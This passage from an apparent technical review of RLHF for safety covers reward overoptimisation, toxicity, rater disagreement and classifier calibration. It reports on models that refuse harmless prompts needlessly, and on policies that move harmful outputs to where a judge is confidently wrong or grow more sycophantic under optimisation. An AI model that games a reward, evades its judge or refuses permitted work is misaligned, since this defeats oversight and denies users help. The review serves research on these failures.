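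Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond keeping the policy closer to the starting model. At any given distance from that model, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but not higher gold scores. This suggests that the penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early. The finding supports Bai and colleagues' suspicion that the penalty might be unnecessary more than it supports Lambert's view that the penalty is the main defence, though early stopping requires knowing when to stop.

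More recent work finds the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the outputs in place of a gold score. The curve above fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models exploited length, a surface feature, more than larger ones did, but correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. Model size has had mixed effects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one with DPO-type methods, whereas Gao and colleagues found that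 policy size made little difference.

All these experiments need a trusted measure of quality, which a contested target does not have. In the X, Y, Z example, suppose again that the safety-first majority would rate X, Y and Z at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority would rate them at 8, 10 and 9. The majority's average rating of the policy's outputs starts at 7.2, rises to 7.3 with β at 1, and falls to 2.2 with β at 0.1. The minority's average starts at 8.5 and rises to 8.6 and then 9.7 at the same values of β. The majority would therefore consider the policy badly overoptimised at the β that gives the minority its highest average, so no single stopping point suits both groups.

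### Toxicity at each stage of training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured how toxicity changes when models train on HH in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They used Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B. They first trained each model with SFT on the chosen responses from about 100,000 pairs, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. The PPO reward model ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

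To test for toxicity, the researchers gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic text. The model continued each sentence five times, Perspective scored the continuations, and they averaged the highest score for each sentence across all the sentences. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same for 1,200 non-toxic sentences and when the instructions encouraged toxic language.

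Li and colleagues attribute this to what each stage learns from. According to Perspective, the chosen responses in HH had an average toxicity of 0.13, with 5.7% scoring above 0.5, while the rejected responses averaged 0.18, with 8.6% above 0.5. SFT imitates the chosen responses, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast within each pair, where the chosen response is usually the less toxic one. The "less harmful" label therefore steers the model away from toxicity only in the second stage, which may merely undo the effect of SFT.

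The explanation fits the direction of both changes, but the researchers did not test it by removing the toxic chosen responses and repeating SFT. The changes are also small enough that noise could account for some of them. Chehbouni and colleagues found that toxic continuations became clearly rarer after training on all of HH, so the negligible result may depend on the models and the method of measurement.

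The toxicity measure, the highest of five scores, depends on how varied the continuations are as well as on how toxic they are on average. Li and colleagues found that the models' outputs became more predictable during training. For Llama 7B, perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT and then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. Five similar continuations are less likely to include an unusually toxic one, so some of the fall in the toxicity score after PPO and DPO could come from a loss of variety.

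Other kinds of harm can also change while the toxicity score stays flat. The models' rate of agreement with stereotypes, such as the claim that members of some group are drug addicts, rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during SFT. The models also became more likely to reveal private information they had been instructed to protect, mainly because of PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues think the helpfulness comparisons taught the models to comply with the latest request. Privacy is therefore the study's best example of policy optimisation making a model worse, although it slightly reduced toxicity.

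### Harm that the reward catches and harm that it misses

Li and colleagues did not separate the toxic outputs that the reward model recognised from those it missed. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, made a similar distinction for harmful responses. They took the reward from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, instead of training a reward model on human comparisons. This probability is an absolute judgement, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, but the formula for the closed-form policy is the same for any reward.

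They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, usually with β at 0.001. At each step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, about 40% of which were harmful requests. For those requests, they tried two main kinds of reward:

- The probability reward was 1 minus the probability of harm, so a response with a 3% chance of being harmful earned 0.97.
- The yes/no reward was 1 if the probability was below 50%, and 0 otherwise.

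On the other prompts, the policy received less reward for refusing. In some runs with the probability reward, it also received more reward for being helpful on those prompts.

Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the responses but had no influence on the reward. Lee and colleagues counted a response as missed harm if one of these reference judges called it harmful while Jev put the probability of harm at about 7% or less. They then compared the first 50 steps of training with the second half. These are the results of the main runs with Llama, according to Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge:

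| Reward | Harmful responses, out of all responses to harmful prompts | Missed harm, out of all responses to harmful prompts | Missed harm, out of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

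With the probability reward, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, including those with Qwen, and seven of the falls were statistically significant. Missed harm made up a larger share of the remaining harm in nine of the 11 runs, because training reduced detected harm faster than missed harm. The second reference judge found less missed harm after training in 10 of the 11 runs.

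With the yes/no reward, missed harm rose significantly in both runs. This met Lee and colleagues' criterion for "escape", in which the policy moves more of its harm to where the judge is confidently wrong. Total harm still fell, slightly in one run and substantially in the other, so a developer who looked only at total harm would have approved of this reward. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

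The closed-form policy suggests why the two rewards differ. Suppose that out of ten replies to a harmful prompt, the starting model writes eight that Jev flags, one harmful reply that it misses, and one refusal. A yes/no reward gives the missed reply and the refusal the same score. Full optimisation eliminates the eight flagged replies and leaves the other two equally likely, so missed harm rises from 10% to 50%. Now suppose Jev gives the missed reply a 5% probability of harm and the refusal 0.1%. Under the probability reward, the refusal scores only 0.049 higher, but with β at 0.01 this multiplies its odds relative to the missed reply by 134, and missed harm falls below 1%.

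Real GRPO runs differ from this calculation, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of eight, but Lee and colleagues' measurements are still consistent with it. With the yes/no reward, all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same score 92% of the time, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. With the probability reward, this happened 70–75% of the time. They ran the yes/no version of Jev only twice, both times with Llama, so the result may not hold for other models. Yes/no verdicts from another judge, GPT-4o mini, increased missed harm in both Llama runs and reduced it in both Qwen runs, but none of these four changes was significant.

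A probability reward does not guarantee a good result either. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and measured missed harm with two reference judges. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, missed harm barely changed in either run. With gpt-oss, it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. If they had used only one judge, they could have overlooked the increase.

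Reference judges can also share the reward's mistakes. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, confidently passed 15 of the same 30. If the two models' errors were independent, the overlap would have been about three. Jev never confidently called a harmless response harmful in that test, but the reference judges seem to have flagged harmless responses during training. Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two training runs that used the probability reward. Of the 60 responses in this set that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstated the level of missed harm by a factor of seven to nine.

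The two people also often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21. They never both called the same missed response harmful, though one or the other did for 33.3% of the 60 responses, so much of what counts as missed harm here is contested. The human labels don't cover the yes/no runs, where the evidence that missed harm grew comes entirely from automated judges. Those judges could have created the apparent rise if their tendency to overstate harm varied with the kind of response, but not if it was constant.

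Rewarding a low probability of harm also made the models respond worse to harmless prompts. Llama lost to its starting version in most helpfulness comparisons until Lee and colleagues added the helpfulness reward. With it, Llama won slightly more than half of them, and HarmBench attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run with the plain probability reward and to 76.9% in the other. Although the reward penalised refusals on such prompts, needless refusals increased more than any kind of missed harm.

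Neither Li and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured severity separately from frequency, so their results do not show whether optimisation makes individual harmful outputs worse.

### Which errors grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact condition for when optimisation makes an unwanted behaviour more common. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any property that a response either has or lacks. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that have the property. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ the average over the rest. With full optimisation, the share changes by

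p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is greater than m₀, and less common if m₁ is smaller. Because of the factor p(1 − p), its frequency changes little when the starting model almost never behaves this way, unless the few such responses have very high scores.

When β is large, comparing m₁ with m₀ amounts to comparing average rewards. When β is small, the few highest-scoring responses dominate both averages. In the X, Y, Z example, Y and Z together have an average score of −0.21, below the refusal's 0, so mild optimisation makes compliance rarer. With β at 2, compliance's share falls from 30% to 29.1%. With β at 1, it is 30.1%, and with β at 0.1 it is 86.4%, because Y's high score then dominates. A developer who compared only the average scores would wrongly expect strong optimisation to make the policy safer.

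In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, average reward scores did predict whether optimisation would make sycophancy more or less common. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others.

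This condition explains much of the evidence on toxicity and harm. In HH, the chosen responses are less toxic than the rejected ones on average, so optimisation should reduce toxicity, as it did in Li and colleagues' second stage. The condition doesn't apply to SFT, which doesn't use a reward. A yes/no reward gives harmful responses that the judge misses the same score as refusals, so they can become more common as the policy abandons the responses that the judge catches. A probability reward can make them less common, as long as the judge assigns them even a slightly higher probability of harm than the alternatives.

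The effect of a reward model's error depends on whether it puts a harmful response above the harmless ones the policy could write instead. If the reward model scores an insult 2 points too high but still 1 point below a civil reply, training makes the insult rarer. If it scores a politely worded demeaning reply only 0.3 points too high, but enough to put it above every alternative, the policy can come to give that reply most of the time when β is small. Random errors that do not favour harmful responses mostly weaken the training signal. This may be why, in Pan and colleagues' tests, policies trained on noisy reward models resisted jailbreaks less well than those trained on corrected ones.

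Developers can check for the dangerous kind of error before training by sampling responses from the starting model, labelling them as harmful or harmless, and comparing the scores of the two groups. The highest scores matter most if they plan to optimise strongly. But the check requires absolute labels, and Lee and colleagues' two annotators seldom agreed on those for the responses that mattered most. When the target is contested, whether a policy passes can depend on which rater labelled the responses.

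## Ways to sharpen the target or keep the disagreement

When raters disagree about what counts as harmful, developers can write more detailed instructions until most raters give the same answer, or keep the conflicting answers and train on all of them. Supporters of detailed instructions think the question causes much of the disagreement, because "Is this harmful?" combines several judgements, and people who agree on each one will still answer differently if they weigh them differently. Supporters of keeping the disagreement think that it shows how a response affects different readers and that tighter instructions would only hide this.

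### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

The simplest way to divide the question is to ask about helpfulness and harm separately. HH did this, but developers often train a single reward model on both kinds of answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead trains a reward model r on helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model c on harm comparisons, where a higher cost means more harm. Policy optimisation then maximises the usual objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, while keeping the average of c at or below a limit the developers choose.

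Unlike an ordinary reward model, the cost model has a zero point. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), raters label each response as harmful or harmless and also compare it with another. For each response, training adds −log σ(s · c) to the Bradley–Terry loss, where c is the response's cost and s is 1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. This pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Two harmful responses can then both have positive costs, with a higher cost for the worse one. When people graded responses for safety, the model's zero fell close to the border between the unsafe and safe grades.

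To enforce the limit, training maximises r − λc, raising the weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the average is below. Suppose a refusal, partial compliance and full compliance have helpfulness scores of 0, 1 and 2 and costs of −2, 1 and 3. The starting model gives them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, β is 1 and the limit is zero. With λ at 0, the best policy would fully comply 37% of the time, at an average cost of 0.69. λ would therefore rise to about 0.15, where the average cost reaches zero. But the policy would still comply, partly or fully, half the time, because the negative costs of its refusals offset the positive costs of complying.

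A lower limit would reduce this, though no limit on an average can rule out individual harmful responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not even guarantee that the trained model meets the average limit, and proposes a version that does so with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

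### Harm by category and severity

Ji and colleagues divide harm into 19 narrower categories, such as insults, discrimination, drugs and privacy violations. Their dataset contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs. Raters marked each pair as safe or assigned it to one or more of the categories. They also compared answers to the same question, which produced 166,800 preference records. Some records have separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and others have one overall label.

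Raters also gave each unsafe pair one of three severity levels. Minor harm causes slight discomfort that people can handle themselves. Moderate harm can injure or kill individuals and needs professional or government help. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. For example, swearing at someone is minor, while organised defamation of a social group that ends in violence is severe. Raters classed 72.5% of the unsafe pairs as moderate.

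Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can record a conflict that a single label would hide. In one pair, both replies explained how to steal classified information from a government database. The raters classed the harm in both as severe, but marked one reply as more helpful and the other as less harmful.

Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between the crowdworkers and GPT-4, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. Bai and colleagues had agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time. But the judgements behind the higher figures were not independent, because the raters saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before giving their own, and the team sent back batches that failed inspection. The higher figures show that people can learn to apply a shared standard, but not that they would have chosen it.

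The categories also overlapped. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and Ji and colleagues say that finer categories were harder to keep distinct. A classifier trained on the severity labels had an F1 score of 0.81 for moderate harm but only 0.49 for minor harm, the level that covers ordinary insults. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Perspective flagged only 11% of the unsafe pairs, probably because text can be harmful without being toxic, such as a politely worded guide to hacking.

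Ji and colleagues then compared policies trained on separate labels with policies trained on single labels. With separate labels, three models beat their starting versions in 87–88% of helpfulness comparisons and 87–94% of harmlessness comparisons. With single labels, the ranges were 81–84% and 86–89%. The policies with separate labels were trained with Safe RLHF and the others with ordinary RLHF, so the algorithm may account for some of the difference between the two groups.

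### From a principle to a list of yes-or-no questions

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaces much of the human labelling with written principles. A language model applies the principles to generate data for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" still leaves the definition of "harmful" to the model.

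A method developed at OpenAI starts from two detailed documents. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe within erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each kind of request one of three responses. If someone asks for criminal advice, the model should apologise briefly and say that it can't help. If someone asks about methods of suicide, it should also decline, but acknowledge the person's emotional state. It should comply with requests that only discuss, translate or classify sensitive material.

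The next step breaks these policies into simple statements about a response, which Mu and colleagues call propositions. For a request for criminal advice, they include:

- The response contains a short apology.
- It clearly says that the model can't comply.
- It criticises the user's request or values.
- It doesn't follow logically from the conversation.
- It provides at least part of what the user asked for.

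A language model grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank the responses, with a plain, polite refusal first, a refusal that lectures the user lower, and a response with forbidden content last. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a response against a whole policy.

The final reward is the score from a helpfulness reward model plus a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic responses so that each response would beat any lower-ranked one by at least 1 point. For example, if the helpfulness model gives 3 to instructions for a crime and 1 to a polite refusal, the weighted sum has to be at least 3 points higher for the refusal. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 human-labelled responses. The largest grader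 judged about 94% of the propositions correctly on average, compared with 75% for the next size down.

The table compares a model trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on safety comparisons from human annotators, and one trained with the rules. The first two columns show human judgments. The last column shows automatic scores on a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Responses to unsafe prompts without forbidden content |
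|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules avoided most of the needless refusals that came with the human data, but they did not produce the safest model. Mu and colleagues summarise the first two columns as an F1 score of 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human data. However, the model without safety training scored 95.8, so a high F1 score is weak evidence of safety. The last column separates the models much better.

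The experiment also doesn't compare a clear target with a vague one, because the human annotators knew the same policies and had detailed instructions for scoring. The difference was in how the policy reached the model being trained, and passing it through preference data caused problems. The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in its data had a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add more refusals as bad examples by hand to get a usable baseline.

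Rules of this kind can also narrow the four difficult cases from earlier:

| Case | Narrower question | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A slur quoted in order to condemn it | Does the writer use the slur, or report someone else's use of it? | Very little |
| A slur that members of the group use among themselves | Do the speaker and the listener belong to the group? | The text alone seldom shows this |
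| A politely worded claim that some group is inferior | Does the text make a demeaning generalisation about a group? | How sweeping it must be, and which groups count |
| Accurate information about drug doses | Does the user express a wish to harm anyone? | What to do when the user gives no reason |

By 2026, developers were also training judges to apply written criteria. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. They started with separate specialist judges for safety, mathematics and code. These specialists can be given written criteria, which for safety cover both harmful assistance and needless refusal. The specialists then supervise a general judge, which has to learn to apply the criteria without being given them.

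Across eight benchmarks, the general judge's average score was about 5% higher, in relative terms, than that of a judge trained on all three subjects at once. The method was meant to fix a problem seen in ordinary mixed training. A judge built on a 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct response in 71.9% of safety pairs before training. Adding mathematics and code data lowered this to 68.0%, and adding safety data then raised it to 82.2%. The judge was still wrong about nearly one pair in five, on a benchmark that treats one response in every pair as correct.

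### Who writes the rules

The main objection to specifying more is that somebody has to choose what to specify. Mu and colleagues assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and agreed on both policies. They leave the design of those policies out of their study, though it is the hardest part when the target is contested. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about Constitutional AI in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They say it bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance.

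The words in a rule can be vague too. Deciding whether a refusal is "judgmental", or whether a remark shows "slight prejudice", is a smaller version of the original problem. Even with OpenAI's detailed policies, human annotators agreed with the automatic labelling on 96% of the prompts it marked for a gentle refusal, but only 85% of those it marked for compliance. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues also had a detailed rubric and still applied different standards.

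Supporters of written rules can reply that unwritten ones are worse. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, although nobody had told them to and the number would not help people elsewhere. A written rule would have been easy to notice and correct, whereas a preference hidden in thousands of labels may be noticed only after training, when changing it means collecting new data. More detailed rules therefore leave the decision to fewer people, but let everyone else see what they decided if the developers publish the rules.

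### How much people disagree, and who disagrees

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test of keeping raters' disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers defined toxicity for the raters as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups.

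The 1,761 responses all concerned gender and came from a model without safety training. The researchers told the model to write some as an empathetic person and others as someone who believes in patriarchy. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and on each of the five qualities they disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses.

This measure is strict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Three people picking options at random would disagree 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better guide, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For toxicity it was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, so people disagreed a great deal with others of their own gender.

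Differences between groups were smaller. Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This is an odds ratio of 0.82, so if a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response as toxic, a comparable man has about a 45% chance. Age, politics, ethnicity and country had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. For emotional awareness, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

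### Training on all the ratings

The researchers then trained seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, they used DPO and changed only how they combined different people's ratings of the same response:

| Method | Label for each response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
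| All ratings | Every rater's answer | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest option | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common answer, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random rater | One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | The shared answer, dropping responses with any disagreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting and about six times as much as requiring consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that treating it as noise makes models less safe.

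The amount of training data could explain part of this. Keeping every toxicity rating meant training on 5,475 of them, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Consensus leaves labels for about 15% of the responses, or roughly 260. The loss was probably greater, because DPO needs pairs in which both responses have a label. The paper does not give the number of pairs in each condition, but the weak result for consensus may come largely from a lack of data.

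Averaging also leaves one label per response, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so data quantity cannot explain its result. The result also weakens the case for preserving disagreement, because averaging discards it. An average of 3 can come from three people who chose 3 or from people who chose 1, 3 and 5. The gain may have come from a more precise estimate of the typical view.

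Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment because there were so few raters and five options. Two raters who disagree always tie, and so do three who choose different options, so the "majority" label must often have been one person's rating picked at random. That would explain why it did hardly better than a random rater. With thirty raters per response, it might have come much closer to the average.

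Even when DPO trains on every rating, conflicting ratings produce a single intermediate preference, so the resulting model does not preserve the separate views. The toxicity score also comes from a single judge, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses. That agreement does not show whether the raters who gave conflicting ratings would all consider the new models less toxic.

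The choice of raters mattered less than the method of combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Models showed less emotional awareness when trained on ratings from the groups that had rated the responses higher on it, perhaps because lenient ratings distinguish less sharply between good and bad responses.

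### Rating scales and training algorithms

Toxicity fell more with finer rating scales: by 0.242 with five options, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point one, so raters never used them. For the two-option version they also dropped every neutral answer, which again reduced the amount of data. Still, the result makes sense for a vague target, because a rater who is unsure can say so on a five-point scale but has to pick a side on a yes-or-no question.

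The researchers also compared DPO with GRPO when training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, using datasets of the same size. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. This is weak evidence against GRPO in general. The reward came from human ratings converted to numbers between 0 and 1, but GRPO learns from responses that the policy has just written, which nobody had rated. Lee and colleagues obtained large reductions in harm with GRPO when a judge could score each new response.

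A comparison in the DPO results supports keeping targets separate. Training on toxicity pairs alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while pooling them with the emotional awareness pairs reduced it by 0.159. Emotional awareness improved about equally with or without pooling. Pooling weakened one target without helping the other, much as mixing helpfulness and harm did in HH.

### One model has to respond in one way

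A model can learn about a range of opinions, but it must give one response at a time. Ali and colleagues accept that their experiments study how ordinary training merges different values into a single pattern of behaviour. They mention three alternatives from other researchers. A model can present several reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user or developer selects, or vary its answers in proportion to how common each view is.

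*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested the third of these on opinion surveys. If 54% of Americans call education spending a top priority and 34% call it important but less urgent, the model should choose those answers 54% and 34% of the time. Training a small Llama model on such percentages reduced the average distance between its answer distribution and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. But training could have unpredictable side effects, and a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

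Matching percentages suits a model that predicts public opinion, but it would work poorly for harmful requests. If 40% of people think a chatbot should answer a dangerous question and it answers 40% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting an answer, so in practice the chatbot would mostly follow the most permissive view. Letting users select a perspective has a similar weakness, since someone who wants harmful instructions would choose a perspective that allows them. Letting users choose seems more reasonable for insults in a private conversation, where only the user is affected.

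A comment filter makes one decision for everyone who reads the page. A site could let each reader set a personal threshold, but the person targeted by a comment would still know that others can see it. Information about disagreement is therefore mainly useful before the decision. Distributional preference learning, for instance, can flag responses that need a person's review or a new rule.

The disagreement also has to be in the data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading models. If both candidate responses express the same outlook, a rater cannot show a preference for another one. Prompting the model for dissimilar candidates made such preferences much easier to learn, and the researchers used this approach to collect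 almost 200,000 comparisons.

### Matching the method to the target

For a vague target, where people hesitate over the same borderline cases, graded ratings from several people are probably the best starting point. The average rating shows roughly how close a case is to the border, and the results for averaging and five-point scales suggest that models can learn from such ratings. More detailed rules can help with the clearer cases, but somebody still has to decide at what rating to act.

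How to handle a contested target depends on why people disagree. If they read the instructions differently, as with the quoted slur, a more specific rule can settle the disagreement. If they understand each other and still disagree, as they may about polite but demeaning claims, a rule only makes one side's view official. Kraus and Kroll, whom Ali and colleagues cite, argue that tasks involving personal values should preserve disagreement. Developers can then see who would object to each possible policy before they choose one, and say openly whose standard they adopted.

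When raters have no stable view, keeping all their answers mostly preserves noise. Developers can drop the question, or set a rule if any consistent answer would do. For example, few people have firm opinions about whether a refusal should begin with an apology, but a rule requiring one gives the model something definite to learn.

Many real cases need a combination of methods. For questions about drug doses, a rule can cover users who say they want to hurt themselves, and graded ratings can help with doses that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Whether to give accurate information to someone who offers no reason is a dispute about values that developers will have to decide no matter how many ratings they collect.

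## The case for and against training classifiers this way

A comment filter applies the developer's chosen standard by giving each text a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers could train such a classifier with RLHF by putting the comment in the prompt, treating the two labels as possible responses, and asking raters which fits better. Reward modelling and policy optimisation then work as they do for a chatbot. A faulty reward can lead a chatbot to write harmful text, while it can lead a classifier to give wrong labels or to give labels with far more confidence than the raters had.

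### How a 60/40 vote becomes 98% confidence

Suppose ten raters judge a sarcastic comment and six choose "toxic". The Bradley–Terry model fits this vote best when "toxic" scores 0.405 higher than "not toxic". If the classifier starts evenly split between the two labels and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "toxic" by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The trained classifier therefore outputs "toxic" with a probability of about 98%.

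From an even start, the odds after training are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1 the classifier reproduces the vote, and any smaller value exaggerates it:

| Raters who choose "toxic" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

"Toxic" is the more likely label in every cell, so β makes no difference to a site that acts on the more likely label. It matters to a site that sends doubtful comments to a moderator. If moderators see every comment with a probability of being toxic between 30% and 70%, then with β at 0.1 they see only comments on which the raters split more evenly than about 52 to 48, and the site would remove the sarcastic comment without review.

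In this idealised case, developers can undo the distortion because training keeps the comments in the same order. Multiplying the log-odds by β turns 98% back into 60%. Real training stops short of the optimum and rarely starts from an even split, so developers would have to estimate the correction from labelled examples. Without a KL penalty, no correction can work, because full optimisation pushes every majority to 100%.

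SFT avoids the problem if its training data includes all ten votes, because its loss is then lowest when the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 60%. But if developers keep only the majority's label, training pushes that probability towards 100%, which can hide doubt as thoroughly as strong optimisation does.

### What comparisons add to labels

People usually turn to RLHF for toxicity because they can recognise it without being able to define it. This is a good reason to learn from human judgements instead of writing a formula, but it supports SFT on labels equally well, since raters can also label a comment "toxic" without defining the word. Neither method helps when raters have no stable view of what is toxic.

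Another argument for RLHF is that comparisons can carry information that single labels lose. When raters choose the more toxic of two comments, they can rank comments that would both get the label "toxic". These comparisons also put all the comments on one scale, so a single cut-off could work for the whole site. Choosing between the labels "toxic" and "not toxic" for one comment adds no information, because it is the same as labelling the comment.

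*Ruddit* (2021) applied this idea to Reddit comments and produced the first dataset of social media comments scored by degree of offensiveness. It used best–worst scaling, in which a rater typically sees four items and picks the two extremes, here the most and least offensive. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods on the sentiment of 3,207 English words and phrases, and found that best–worst scaling gave more reliable scores, especially with few annotations per item. The improvement may be smaller for toxicity, since people probably agree more about the sentiment of a word than about whether a comment is toxic.

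The best evidence that such comparisons improve a classifier comes from Kim, Shin and Kang's *Prefer to Classify* (2023). They showed crowdworkers 5,000 pairs of sentences and asked, for example, which sentence was more positive. They trained the classifier on ordinary labels, but also trained it to predict the workers' choices and penalised it when it was less confident about the preferred sentence than about the other.

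The researchers measured expected calibration error, which groups a model's predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in its predictions and 80% of them are right, its error is 10 percentage points. Training with the comparisons gave an error of 6.09%, compared with 9.19% when the same number of ordinary labels was added instead. The comparisons evidently gave the classifier information about degree that the extra labels did not.

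This result supports collecting comparisons but not RLHF in particular, because Kim and colleagues used neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The result was also for sentiment rather than toxicity. Their other tests included a hate-speech dataset, but the comparisons in those tests came from GPT-3, at about a hundredth of the price of human ones. They also derived comparisons from existing vote counts at no extra cost. If nine out of ten raters call one text positive and six out of ten say the same of another, the first is probably more positive. A dataset that keeps every vote therefore already contains some of the information that comparisons would provide.

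### ClaHF: preferences made from labels

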